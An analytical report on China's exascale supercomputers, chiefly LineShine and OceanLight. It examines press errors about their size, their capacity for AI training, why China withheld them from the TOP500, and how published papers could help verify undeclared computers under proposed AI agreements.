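Journalists who wrote about LineShine in May had accurate papers to work from, and several still got its size badly wrong.

The worst mistake was in the number of cores. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* correctly reported 40,960 processors with 304 cores each, but gave the total as 2,451,840. The correct product is 12,451,840, so someone had dropped the first digit. The article was online by 17 May, when NewMaxx (2026) linked to it. On 18 May TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiwei, reported "more than 2.45 million" cores. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* printed the same number.

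The error did not begin in the research papers. Zhang and colleagues, whose work these articles describe, gave no total core count for the machine, and Zhou and colleagues had given 12.4 million a month earlier. Several journalists are unlikely to have dropped the same digit independently, so the later articles probably repeat a single mistake. Tom's Hardware is the earliest outlet known to have printed it, though Jiwei's article could be older. Dividing the printed figure of 2,451,840 cores by the 304 cores in each processor would have exposed the mistake, because the result is not a whole number.

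The second mistake was to confuse a program's speed with the computer's. Zhang and colleagues reported that their training run sustained 1.54 exaflop/s in BFloat16, a 16-bit number format for AI. That was only 15.7% of what the processors could do in that format. TechNode wrote that LineShine "delivers performance of up to 1.54 exaFLOPS". On 16 June, a week before the official entry, *China Has Made A Supercomputer Work Without A GPU* (Fadilpasic, 2026) still described a machine "capable of over 1.5 exaflops". Anyone who compared that number with the TOP500 would have expected LineShine to rank second, between El Capitan and Frontier.

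The paper's abstract made this mistake easy because it gives the speed without the precision, which appears later in the paper. The abstract also uses the phrase "peaks at 2.16 EFLOP/s" for a measured speed that excludes the time spent on communication and on reading and writing data. The theoretical peak of the nodes was 9.8 exaflop/s in BFloat16. Tom's Hardware put 1.54 exaflop/s in its headline, but further down it correctly worked out the double-precision peak as 2.47 exaflop/s, the best estimate in any of these news articles.

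The headline also called the cores "Huawei-designed", but the Tom's Hardware article said that the Shenzhen centre had not disclosed who developed the LX2, and attributed the Huawei claim to the analyst Jon Peddie. TechRadar repeated the claim as fact. Peddie may be right, since Zhou and colleagues ran their program with a mathematical library called KML, which is also the name of Huawei's library for its own Arm processors. But Dongarra wrote in June that the manufacturer was "not stated", so the official disclosures did not settle the question.

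A reader who commented under the Tom's Hardware article made a subtler error. He started from the correct peak of 60.3 teraflop/s and guessed that ordinary vector units produced it, with each core performing 64 operations per cycle. That required a clock speed of 3.1 gigahertz, which he thought plausible for a chip made with 5-nanometre technology. Each core actually performs 128 operations per cycle at 1.55 gigahertz, which gives the same peak, but he had judged the manufacturing process plausible based on the wrong clock speed. Because different clock speeds can produce the same peak, a processor's peak speed is weak evidence of how advanced the factory is.

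Some people missed the papers altogether. When LineShine entered the ranking, TechSpot called it "previously unannounced", seven weeks after Ling's article.

Some of the discrepancies came from the papers rather than from journalists. The paper on wave propagation that describes the matrix unit gives a clock speed of 1.6 gigahertz, which would raise the LX2's peak by 3%. It also gives one terabyte of DDR memory for each half of the processor, eight times as much as the other papers do. The work may have used a differently equipped test machine. An outsider relying only on this paper would have estimated the processor's speed well but greatly overestimated the memory.

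### The 2026 Gordon Bell Prize

Dongarra reports that 14 submissions for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes used LineShine. Six became finalists, three for the main prize and three for the climate modelling prize. The machine's owner had only just unveiled it, so many teams must have had access months before the public knew about it.

The hardware may have helped. An LX2 has to perform only about 15 operations on each byte it fetches from HBM to stay busy, compared with about 45 for OceanLight's processor and nearly 100 for Tianhe-3's. The advantage is limited, because HBM is small and data from DDR5 requires about 240 operations per byte. Zhou and colleagues had to copy data into HBM before each large calculation and fetch the next batch while the processor worked. But LineShine's users could program with familiar tools such as PyTorch, a standard AI library.

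In November the ACM gave the main Gordon Bell Prize to a team of ten from Chinese institutions, according to *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize*, a press release reprinted by Swayne (2026). The team simulated the electrons in a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms that helps an enzyme turn nitrogen into ammonia. Their program sustained 1.456 exaflop/s in double precision on 20,480 LineShine nodes. None of the OceanLight papers discussed earlier contains a measurement like this. Even without a Linpack score, it would have shown that LineShine was exascale by measured speed as well as by peak.

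The winners gave their result as 58.9% of "the machine peak". Dividing that result by 58.9% gives 2.47 exaflop/s, which is the peak of the 20,480 nodes they used. The result is 53% of the official peak of 2.736 exaflop/s. A reader who relied on the prize announcement in November, five months after the official figure came out, would therefore have underestimated the machine's peak by 10%, as would a reader of the April papers.

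The winners also used a second exascale computer, which they called China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). It is not on the TOP500, and it appears to be neither OceanLight nor Tianhe-3, because it uses GPU-like accelerators. Zhou and colleagues ran their model on it too. They described it as having 5,632 nodes, each with eight accelerators that can reach 32.7 teraflop/s in double precision:

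5,632 nodes × 8 accelerators × 32.7 teraflop/s = 1.47 exaflop/s

Their measured speed supports the rating. In single precision they reached 1.048 exaflop/s, or 35.52% of peak, which implies 65.5 teraflop/s per accelerator, the same as their stated hardware figure. They called the 5,632 nodes "the full machine", but that phrase was also used for a count that omitted a tenth of LineShine, so CNIS may be somewhat larger.

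Zhou and colleagues did not name the owner, city or manufacturer of CNIS. They wrote that its main processors are "CISC", a type now represented mainly by x86, and that its software is compatible with ROCm, AMD's software for its GPUs. Both details fit Hygon's AMD-derived chips, which Sugon had planned to use in its exascale machine. CNIS could be a late result of that project, but nobody has published evidence of a direct link.

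### How far LineShine can stand for a hidden machine

The test was easier than it looks, because the papers disclosed LineShine's size only in the month when the centre unveiled it, and the machine's designer co-authored the first of them. By then the owner had evidently decided that exact figures could be published. The papers appeared about two months before the TOP500 list, but there is no evidence that they preceded the owner's announcement.

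The pilot papers are a better guide to what users publish while a machine's owner is still cautious. Their figures of "over 256 cores" and "at or above 1.3 GHz" are true but well below the real values. Guo and colleagues used much the same phrases as *Matrix-PIC* and *POLAR-PIC*, including the name "LS pilot system". The centre may have given its early users an approved description, although they could also have copied it from one another. At that stage an outsider could estimate the processor's speed to within a factor of about three, but had no basis for estimating the size of the final machine.

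OceanLight's owner has kept it off the TOP500 for five years, yet its users published a nearly complete processor count in the first year, so an owner who avoids the ranking may still allow papers. For a machine like OceanLight, the April papers on LineShine are a fair guide, and they suggest that an estimate will be about a tenth too low. For a machine that the owner wants to keep secret, even the pilot papers may overstate how much publications will reveal, because the owner could forbid its users to publish at all.

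The example is also subject to selection bias. People recognised the LS pilot system in the flame paper only because LineShine later became famous. Other papers may mention small test systems that grew into unannounced large computers, or that never grew at all. Without knowing how many of each there are, one cannot say how often a pilot with a few hundred nodes is a sign of an exascale machine.

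## How much AI training these machines could support

LineShine's first place on the TOP500 is a poor guide to its value for AI, because the list ranks machines in double precision and AI developers mostly train at 16 bits or fewer. In double precision, LineShine's LX2 processor reaches 60.3 teraflop/s, almost as fast as the H100, the Nvidia GPU that many AI companies adopted in 2023, which Nvidia rates at up to 67. At those lower precisions, the H100 is about four times as fast as the LX2.

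### From double to half precision

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The program calculates each step from a sample of the data, so the steps are already imprecise and small rounding errors do little extra harm. Low-precision multipliers also take up less of the chip, because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. OceanLight's processor and the LX2 are four times as fast in half precision (16-bit) as in double. The H100 is about 15 times as fast, because Nvidia gave much more of the chip to 16-bit arithmetic.

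The Next Platform puts OceanLight's processor at 55.3 teraflop/s in half precision, and Dongarra puts the LX2 at 241.2:

OceanLight: 107,520 processors × 55.3 teraflop/s = 5.9 exaflop/s

LineShine: 45,360 processors × 241.2 teraflop/s = 10.9 exaflop/s

To convert these speeds into H100s, we use 989 teraflop/s per chip, Nvidia's specified peak for ordinary training. Nvidia's headline figure of 1,979 teraflop/s applies only when half the numbers in certain tables are zeros that the chip can skip. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of earlier projects includes a run in which 6,144 H100s sustained 1.42 exaflop/s at 23% of peak. This implies a peak of about 1,000 teraflop/s per chip, which supports the lower figure.

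The table adds two machines for comparison, CNIS and Germany's JUPITER Booster. Speeds are theoretical peaks in exaflop/s.

| Machine | Double precision | Half precision | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | 1.42 to 1.51 | 5.7 to 5.9 | 5,700 to 6,000 |
| LineShine | 2.74 | 10.9 | 11,000 |
| CNIS | 1.47 | 21.2 | 21,000 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.23 | 23.3 | 23,500 |

Of the four machines, JUPITER has the lowest peak in double precision and the highest in half precision. According to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), it contains 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each includes a GPU about as fast as an H100. CNIS, the unlisted Chinese machine that appeared in papers alongside LineShine, has nearly twice LineShine's capacity for AI. Its figure is less certain because it depends on Zhou and colleagues' rating of 470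 teraflop/s per accelerator, and they ran their own program in single precision. If Tianhe-3's processor is also four times as fast in half precision as in double, the machine's half-precision peak is 5 to 6.4 exaflop/s, about the same as OceanLight's.

None of these machines is large by the standards of AI companies. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 100,000 H100s in 2024. The largest clusters of 2026 contain hundreds of thousands of newer chips, many of them more than twice as fast as an H100. A cluster of 300,000 such chips would have more than 50 times LineShine's capacity.

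The comparison is even less favourable at 8 bits, which some developers now use for part of their training. The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers as with 16-bit ones. Zhang and colleagues list the LX2 at 960 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, so Lockwood (2026) can't be entirely right when he writes in *ISC'26 recap* that LineShine has no 8-bit support. He may have meant 8-bit floating-point numbers, which aren't among the formats Dongarra lists.

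LineShine's mixed-precision benchmark result supports the same conclusion. The machine reached 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, or 72% of its half-precision peak, and ranked fourth. That was 3.6 times its Linpack score, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan. TOP500 (2026) attributed the difference to LineShine's lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. But HPL-MxP, like Linpack, consists mostly of large, regular calculations that processors handle efficiently. Training is much less regular, and the best published training speed on LineShine is only a fifth of its HPL-MxP result.

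### What teams have trained on them

The best-known AI project on OceanLight is BaGuaLu, a system for training very large language models. Researchers from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions presented it in 2022. They reported training a model with 14.5 trillion parameters on 96,000 processors (37.44 million cores) at just over one exaflop/s in mixed precision, about 19% of those processors' half-precision peak. They also wrote that the system could train a model with 174 trillion parameters.

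These parameter counts are less impressive than they sound. BaGuaLu's models are mixtures of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so adding experts increases the number of parameters without adding much arithmetic per step. Measuring training speed also takes only a few steps, whereas finishing a model takes many thousands. The project is not known to have produced a finished model of either size.

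The Next Platform doubted the larger claim for a different reason. It took 14.5 trillion parameters as the most that 96,000 processors could hold in single precision, and could not see how the team would reach 174 trillion without 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. But memory was not the limit. A common method of mixed-precision training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and a running record of earlier ones:

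174 trillion parameters × 16 bytes = 2.8 petabytes

The 96,000 processors have 96 gigabytes each, or 9.2 petabytes in total, so the model would fit easily. The team showed that OceanLight could hold an enormous model and train a smaller one at a useful speed. At one exaflop/s, OceanLight would take less than four days to perform the 3.14 × 10^23 operations that OpenAI reported for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model.

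Later work found similar efficiency on OceanLight. Guo and colleagues simulated flames using neural networks in place of slow chemical calculations, and reached 21.8% of peak performance in mixed precision. They had already trained the networks, and running a network is easier than training one. They attributed part of the lost performance to the processor's lack of special hardware for functions such as exponentials, which neural networks use constantly.

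Zhang and colleagues trained a satellite-image model with 6.3 billion parameters on LineShine at 1.54 exaflop/s. That speed is modest compared with an earlier project in their own comparison table, which sustained 2.17 exaflop/s on 12,288 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100.

The speed test lasted only 20 steps, and its length can be estimated. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a small piece of the data, and the team processed 252 million tokens per step:

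6 × 6.3 billion parameters × 252 million tokens = 9.5 × 10^18 operations

At 1.54 exaflop/s, a step takes about 6.2 seconds and the whole test about two minutes. (Their timing on a single node, adjusted for the efficiency lost at full scale, gives 6.6 seconds.)

The team did train for longer than that. They took a model they had already partly trained and ran 50 more steps on the full machine, reaching an accuracy that four nodes had not reached after more than 5,000 steps. This is weaker evidence for large machines than it seems, because the full machine had 5,120 times as many nodes, each with the same workload, so its 50 steps covered about 50 times as much data as 5,000 steps on four nodes. Those 50 steps also took only about five minutes and 5 × 10^20 operations, far fewer than were used to train GPT-3.

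Zhou and colleagues report that they fully trained only the smallest of their three models of the forces between atoms, which has 1.09 billion parameters, because time and computing power were limited. They used the other two, including the 11.5-billion-parameter model with which they reached 1.2 exaflop/s, only to measure speed.

### Memory, network and software

OceanLight's slow memory is less of a handicap for AI than for simulations. In half precision, its processor has to perform about 180 operations per byte fetched to stay busy, compared with nearly 300 for an H100. The bigger problem is that matching one H100 takes 18 of OceanLight's processors. A program therefore has to divide the model or data into many more pieces, and the network has to carry traffic that would stay inside a single GPU.

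LineShine has a milder version of the same problem, since four LX2s match an H100. Its fast memory is also fragmented, with the HBM in each LX2 split into eight separate 4-gigabyte parts. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 6.3-billion-parameter model needs about 100 gigabytes, so Zhang and colleagues had to keep most of it in slower DDR memory or spread it over several nodes. They measured 450 gigabytes per second when a cluster of cores read from its own HBM, but only 45 when it read from the other processor in the same node. By comparison, GPUs in a JUPITER node can exchange data at 300 gigabytes per second.

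The upper part of the network limits communication between nodes. Lockwood inferred from a diagram by LineShine's chief designer that the top layer can carry only about an eighth of the data that the nodes can send. Most traffic therefore has to stay between neighbouring nodes. Zhang and colleagues arranged their program to do this, but it still lost 24% of its efficiency when scaled from one node to 20,480.

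Software made the largest difference. With the standard mathematical library, one training step on a single node took 51 seconds. Better use of HBM cut that to 26, new routines for the matrix units to 7.7, and changes to communication and scheduling to 5. Without this tuning, the program would have run at about 2% of peak. PyTorch, the AI library the team used, is designed for machines where a GPU does the arithmetic while an ordinary processor prepares the next task. On LineShine the same cores do both, and the preparation took 24% of the time until the team moved it to a separate thread.

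CNIS seems easier to use than LineShine, probably because its accelerators resemble GPUs and run software compatible with AMD's. Zhou and colleagues sped up their program by a factor of 2.7 to 2.9 on CNIS and 4.1 to 5 on LineShine, which suggests that the untuned version already ran closer to its potential speed on CNIS.

Software limits are the easiest to remove, so today's efficiency may understate what a determined owner could achieve in a few years. The owner would still need more electricity than with H100s. LineShine's LX2 processors draw 690 watts each, close to the H100's maximum of 700, but have only about a quarter of its half-precision peak performance.

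### A run of 10^26 operations

The time that a training run takes depends on the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the program sustains. The published results for AI training on OceanLight and LineShine lie between 16% and 24%, so 20% is a fair assumption. For LineShine:

10^26 operations ÷ (10.9 × 10^18 per second × 0.20) = 4.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 17 months

The table also shows 40%, a good result on GPUs and an optimistic one for these machines.

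| Machine | Months at 20% utilisation | Months at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | 32 | 16 |
| LineShine | 17 | 9 |
| CNIS | 9 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 H100s | 2 | 1 |

All of these times assume that the whole machine works on one model without a break. In practice, parts fail and the program has to restart from a saved copy. The owner would also have to turn away every other user, a serious drawback for a machine built for science. Lockwood called LineShine a system designed for double precision first that is "not trying to masquerade as an AI machine". Dongarra's report, by contrast, describes it as a machine for both simulation and AI. The two descriptions are compatible if "AI" here means the kind of work LineShine's users have published, which uses models of a few billion parameters for scientific problems.

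### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At 20% utilisation, LineShine could perform that many in 53 days and OceanLight in a little over three months. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies above 10^26 operations, which would take LineShine more than a year of exclusive use. Both laws regulate companies that offer models in the EU or California respectively, so neither would cover a Chinese government laboratory that kept its model to itself.

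These machines would fall below the hardware threshold that the United States once set for reporting AI clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners to report AI clusters that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. LineShine's half-precision peak is about a ninth of that, and OceanLight's is about a seventeenth. The order also counted integer operations, but LineShine reaches less than half the threshold even with 8-bit integers.

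Some proposed thresholds are far lower. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, drafted a treaty under which states would monitor any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. Thirty-three LineShine nodes, about an eighth of a cabinet, would exceed that threshold. So would the 256-node pilot system that Guo and colleagues used in 2025, which had about as much capacity as 125 H100s.

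## Why the machines appeared in papers but not in the ranking

OceanLight's users published its processor count, processor speed and a prize-winning result, yet its owner never sent the TOP500 the short form that would have put it on the list. The scientists may have published against the owner's wishes, in which case the papers are leaks. The owner may have tolerated papers while staying out of the ranking. Or the government may have used the papers to let foreigners know about the machine without announcing it. Which explanation is right matters because a government can stop papers it permits or encourages, but it can't count on stopping leaks.

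### The ban on submitting

Jack Dongarra gave the most direct explanation. According to Tom's Hardware, he told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that Chinese colleagues had said they were not permitted to submit information about their machines. In 2022, the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* quoted a Chinese scientist, who was not authorized to speak to journalists, as saying that providing data to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely".

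One account is second-hand and the other anonymous, but both originated with people who would have been subject to a ban. These people also had little reason to invent a ban, since they seemed to want their work known. Dongarra told Ling in 2023 that Chinese scientists seemed "quite proud of the machines they have", and The Next Platform's contact in China was unhappy that the work would go unrecognised.

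Nobody has published the order or said who issued it. It seems to have been narrow, since it did not stop scientists from writing papers. It also may not have covered every owner, because smaller Chinese systems seem to have kept joining the list until 2023. The scientist who spoke in 2022 was describing research institutions, so the late entries may have come from companies. The flagships were already missing in 2021, so their absence can't be due to the tightening of US chip export rules that The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* gives as the reason China stopped submitting in 2023.

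### Avoiding American sanctions

Most writers explain a ban as a response to US export restrictions. The US government imposed these on the organisations behind OceanLight and Tianhe-3 in April 2021, a month after the reported Linpack tests. But The Next Platform's contact was complaining about the lost recognition that April, so somebody had decided on silence either before the restrictions or within weeks of them.

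China had also held back a flagship two years earlier. TechNode's *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'* (2019) summarises a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that China had kept a new Sugon machine off the June 2019 list. The machine was supposedly more than 50% faster than the best American ones, which is consistent with both withdrawn entries that HPCwire later described. If China was trying to placate Washington, it failed, because the US government blacklisted five more Chinese supercomputing organisations that month.

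The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for the ban. The scientist quoted in 2022 blamed worsening relations with the United States, but Dongarra was speculating when he told Ling that a Chinese No. 1 might provoke Washington into restricting more technology. A year later, Asia Financial wrote without qualification that the results were missing "because Beijing fears the US might take even tougher action".

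It is also unclear what keeping the machines off the list would have protected. By the June 2021 list, the United States had already restricted both machines' builders, and from that autumn American officials could read the prize paper. The explanation is more plausible if Beijing feared publicity rather than what American officials might learn. First place on the TOP500 makes headlines, which give politicians a reason to act. LineShine's debut had some of this effect. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation responded by calling for stronger controls on the export and manufacture of ordinary processors for China, according to World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*, a reposted news report.

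### Losing first place to Frontier

In November 2021, The Next Platform asked supercomputing leaders at national laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe why China had kept quiet. They were baffled and attributed it to politics. Some people it spoke to suspected that China did not want to take first place only to lose it to Frontier. The publication said it had not confirmed any single reason.

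It would have been reasonable to worry that OceanLight, if entered in June 2021, might lead the list for only six months, because people expected Frontier to appear that November. TaihuLight had led for two years and Tianhe-2 for three. Frontier turned out to be late, so OceanLight would have led for a year.

But even a short lead would have been better than none, and China's earlier top-ranked machines stayed on the list after losing first place. By Kahaner's figures, Tianhe-3 would even have beaten Frontier's first score. Fear of losing a lead also can't explain why OceanLight is still missing in 2026, when it would no longer rank first. This explanation is conjecture by outsiders, and at best it covers the first year.

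The Next Platform reported another opinion, which it called a bit "out there", that China was boycotting the list to make it worthless, so that American victories would look hollow. LineShine's entry counts against this. When the machine kept first place in November 2026, People's Daily wrote that the result "once again proves the machine's real-world performance and stability". A government that wanted to discredit the ranking would not let its main newspaper cite it as proof of performance.

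### The 2023 disclosure and China's own list

More details of OceanLight came out in November 2023 at the SC23 conference in Denver. The South China Morning Post reported that China had "unveiled" a secret machine, although scientists had been describing it in papers for two years. The scientists presented their score of 5 exaflop/s on the mixed-precision benchmark, about half of Frontier's 9.95. (The newspaper's claim that OceanLight maintains over 85% of its peak "in regular operation" must refer to this benchmark.)

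The score weakens another of The Next Platform's 2021 suggestions, that China wanted recognition for its machines without publishing benchmark figures. By 2023 OceanLight's scientists were willing to present a benchmark figure in the United States, even one relevant to AI. They still did not publish a Linpack score, which would have shown the machine's place on the TOP500. A specific rule about the TOP500 explains that choice, whereas a general wish to hide OceanLight's abilities does not.

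China's own Top 100 list gives the Linpack score and core count of its No. 1 machine, but Tom's Hardware noted that the list describes that machine and several others without a name or an operator. Dongarra believes that the list leaves out some of the largest machines. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues likewise described CNIS, the unlisted machine with GPU-like accelerators, without naming its owner.

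These omissions are the best evidence for the sanctions explanation. The US government needs an organisation's name to put it on the Entity List, whereas rivalry with Frontier would be no reason to hide an operator's name on a domestic list. The Wuxi centre is named on OceanLight papers, but it had been on the Entity List since 2021 and had less to lose. However, a routine secrecy rule could also explain the omissions, and the compilers' reasons are not public.

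### LineShine and the question of public money

LineShine's owner entered it in the June 2026 list, the first it could have joined, since Lockwood dates the machine's first power-on to December 2025. The TOP500 entry names the site, manufacturer, processor, network and operating system. According to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026), the chief designer, Lu Yutong, collected the award in Hamburg. Addison Snell, an analyst at Intersect360 Research, was not surprised that China had such a machine, but said "the surprise is that they wanted the acknowledgment."

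The only explanation from people close to the project reached the press through Dongarra. According to World Trade Scanner, he heard during a visit to China that LineShine had no government funding and that its designers therefore felt they were allowed to submit it. The Next Web repeats this account, and Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* mentions the lack of public funding without naming a source. Dongarra's technical report on the machine doesn't discuss funding.

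If the account is right, a rule that applies only to state-funded machines would keep OceanLight and Tianhe-3 off the list and leave LineShine free to enter. The Next Platform wrote that the Chinese government had backed the first two with billions of dollars.

Public records make "no government funding" hard to accept literally. The Ministry of Science and Technology established the Shenzhen centre in 2009. In June 2023 the city issued a building permit for the centre's upgrade under its rules for government-invested projects, with its science and technology commission named as the land user. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's list of major projects for 2026 (*深圳市2026年重大项目清单*) places the upgrade under the city's science and technology bureau and a local development company.

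None of this shows who bought the computer. The permit covers the construction of three buildings with about 117,000 square metres of floor space, of which LineShine occupies 333 by Dongarra's figures. The project list gives the responsible organisations, not the funders, and includes commercial projects such as a China Unicom building.

The money could have come from Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which the TOP500 lists as the manufacturer. Dongarra lists it as a limited company, but Lockwood describes it as the cloud-services arm of the national centre, so its money may come indirectly from public funds. Dongarra's informants may have meant only that LineShine received nothing from the central government's exascale programme. In that case, a rule that covered only the programme's machines would not have applied to it. This reading reconciles their claim with the records, but no document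 confirms it.

Whoever paid, Beijing almost certainly approved of the entry or at least did not object. Lu directs the national supercomputing centres in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, and would have taken a large risk by defying a ban on entering the most visible ranking in her field. The state press also celebrated the result.

CTyun HPC, the one known Chinese newcomer on the November 2026 list, offers a small further test of these explanations. It is a cloud system run by China Telecom. ServerNews reports that it uses Hygon processors, which had last appeared in a new entry in 2018, and accelerators from another Chinese company, MetaX. China Telecom is state-controlled but sells computing as a business, so its machine fits a rule that applies to government research projects and not to companies. It fits the sanctions explanation less well, because the entry names Hygon, which has been on the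 Entity List since 2019.

The ban is unlikely to have ended completely, because OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and CNIS stayed off both 2026 lists, although their owners may see little point in entering older machines that would rank fourth or lower. A ban that exempts machines outside the state programme therefore best explains why submissions stopped and then resumed. This explanation relies heavily on what Dongarra's colleagues told him.

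### How far LineShine depends on foreign parts

Tom's Hardware suggested a second reason for the entry, which is that LineShine uses no Western parts for Washington to cut off. When the Shenzhen centre announced the machine on 24 April 2026, it promised "no foreign-made components", according to Tom's Hardware's *China announces CPU-only exascale supercomputer with 47,000 homemade processors*. China Electronics News (2026), relaying the centre's account, adds that LineShine's processor contains the first high-bandwidth memory made in China.

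The claim is plausible for the finished parts, but it doesn't cover everything that went into them. The processors use an instruction set licensed from Arm, a British company under Japanese control. Arm told reporters that it complies with export laws in China. LineShine's TOP500 entry also lists OpenMPI, open-source software with developers in many countries, though Washington could not easily cut off access to it.

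The factory that made LineShine's processors matters more, but the designers have not disclosed its name or the technology it used. Tom's Hardware considers the Chinese company SMIC the obvious candidate, but only by elimination. Chinese chip factories have relied on imported machinery, which the United States also restricts, so a computer without foreign parts may still depend on foreign tools. The designers published almost everything else about LineShine but withheld the name that American officials could use most, which suggests that they still see something to protect.

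Domestic parts also don't explain why LineShine entered the ranking when OceanLight had not, since OceanLight and Tianhe-3 use Chinese processors too. If homegrown processors had been enough to remove the fear of sanctions, both machines could have entered in 2021. The sanctions explanation therefore needs an extra assumption to account for LineShine's entry, for example that China had become less vulnerable by 2026 or that Beijing now preferred to show that the controls had failed. People's Daily points to the second when it presents LineShine as a triumph over "severe technological blockades". But the sanctions explanation is hard to disprove if it can fit both silence and publicity.

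### Leaks, permission or signals

The OceanLight papers were not leaks, since staff of the Wuxi centre co-wrote some of them and new ones kept appearing for four years. An owner who objected could have cut off the users' access after the first paper. The Linpack scores, however, may have been leaked.

The Next Platform also described the prize papers as a possible "soft announce". That description fits LineShine, whose chief designer co-wrote two of the early papers. For OceanLight, there is no evidence that anyone planned the papers as a message. Scientists need publications, and the prize team had to describe the machine to compete. It would have written much the same paper whether or not the government encouraged it.

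Tianhe-3 also doesn't fit well with the idea that the government was sending signals to impress foreigners. By most accounts it is the larger of the two machines, but no paper stated its total size until 2026, and outsiders wrote that one. A government with that aim would probably have shown off Tianhe-3 as well.

The most likely explanation for the OceanLight papers is that researchers had permission to publish them, and such permission may have varied from one machine to another. The scientist who spoke to the South China Morning Post in 2023 said that OceanLight was not China's most powerful supercomputer and that the most powerful one remained undisclosed. That machine may have been Tianhe-3, whose processor NUDT researchers had already described in print. If it was a different machine, no known paper has revealed it.

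## What publications can reveal about undeclared government computers

No state has to declare its supercomputers today, but several groups have proposed agreements that would require states to do so, mainly to limit the development of dangerous AI. Inspectors would then check declarations for correctness, meaning that the declared computers do only what their owners say, and for completeness, meaning that no computer is missing. Parshall (2026) borrows these two terms from arms control in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*.

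Scientific papers could help check whether a government has declared all its computers, a task that has been neglected. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals and found that the proposals focus mostly on controlling computers that inspectors already know about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But its scheme relies on special hardware inside the data centres, which inspectors can't install at sites they haven't found.

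### What states would have to declare

The strictest proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would require everyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s to declare it to the national authorities, who would compare the declarations with records of where chips had gone. Of two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, one would regulate computers above 10^17 operations per second and ban those above 10^19, and the other would regulate those above 10^18 and ban those above 10^20.

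OceanLight and LineShine are both far above all the thresholds for regulation when measured by peak half-precision performance, and LineShine, at 1.09 × 10^19, is also slightly above the lower of the two thresholds for a ban. LineShine would be below both ban thresholds if measured by its double-precision peak. An agreement therefore has to specify the precision, or a state could choose whichever figure suits it.

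An agreement also has to specify which types of chip it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI accelerators and leave ordinary processors for later research. LineShine has no accelerators, so an agreement with the same scope would not cover the fastest machine on the TOP500.

### Existence, size, location and use

Suppose OceanLight's owner had been required to declare the machine but had not. Research papers would give inspectors much better evidence of its existence and size than of its location and use.

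Publications are strong evidence that a machine exists. Several teams described OceanLight over four years, and their processor counts, speeds and percentages of peak mostly agree. Inventing such a record would take many scientists and a lot of care. The government could more easily reply that the machine in the papers is one it has already declared under another name. The confusion between Tianhe-3 and Tianhe Xingyi showed that names are little help in checking this, so inspectors would do better to match the hardware. For example, a declared machine with 40,960 processors can't be the one on which a team used 107,520.

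Papers can also give a good estimate of size once users are free to write about the whole machine. The OceanLight counts agree to within about 5%, and the LineShine papers fell about 10% short. Errors that small matter only for a machine close to a regulatory threshold. Tianhe-3's size is less certain, but either published figure would put it well above the thresholds.

Before LineShine's owner was ready to disclose it, papers described only the one-cabinet pilot system. They would have been a useful warning only if the threshold for declaring a computer was low enough to cover the pilot. MIRI's draft would have required a separate declaration for the pilot, so inspectors who read the flame paper in August 2025 could have asked about it eight months before the Shenzhen centre unveiled the full machine, but they would have had no grounds to ask under a threshold of 10^18 operations per second.

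Publications are weak evidence of where a computer is. After five years of papers, it is still unclear whether OceanLight is in Wuxi or Qingdao. Inspectors might not have to work out a computer's location themselves, though. If the agreement let them, they could show the government a paper that mentions the computer and ask where it is.

Papers reveal least about how a machine is used, because they describe only the work that somebody chose to publish. The Sycamore run took OceanLight 304 seconds, about one hundred-thousandth of a year, and the users' papers on flames, climate and magnets are compatible with almost any use of the remaining time. Papers can offer some evidence against a very large training run. One of 10^26 operations would occupy the whole of LineShine for more than a year at the efficiency its users have achieved. If outside teams kept publishing new full-machine runs throughout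 that year, the owner was probably not training a model on that scale. But papers appear months after the work, so this evidence would come late, and it would not rule out a smaller training run.

### What silence is worth

Everything known about these machines comes from people who published or talked. The share that has been detected can't be calculated, because the total number of machines is unknown. Papers have revealed OceanLight, Tianhe-3, LineShine and CNIS. The record would look the same whether these are all of China's exascale machines or only half, with four others whose users never publish.

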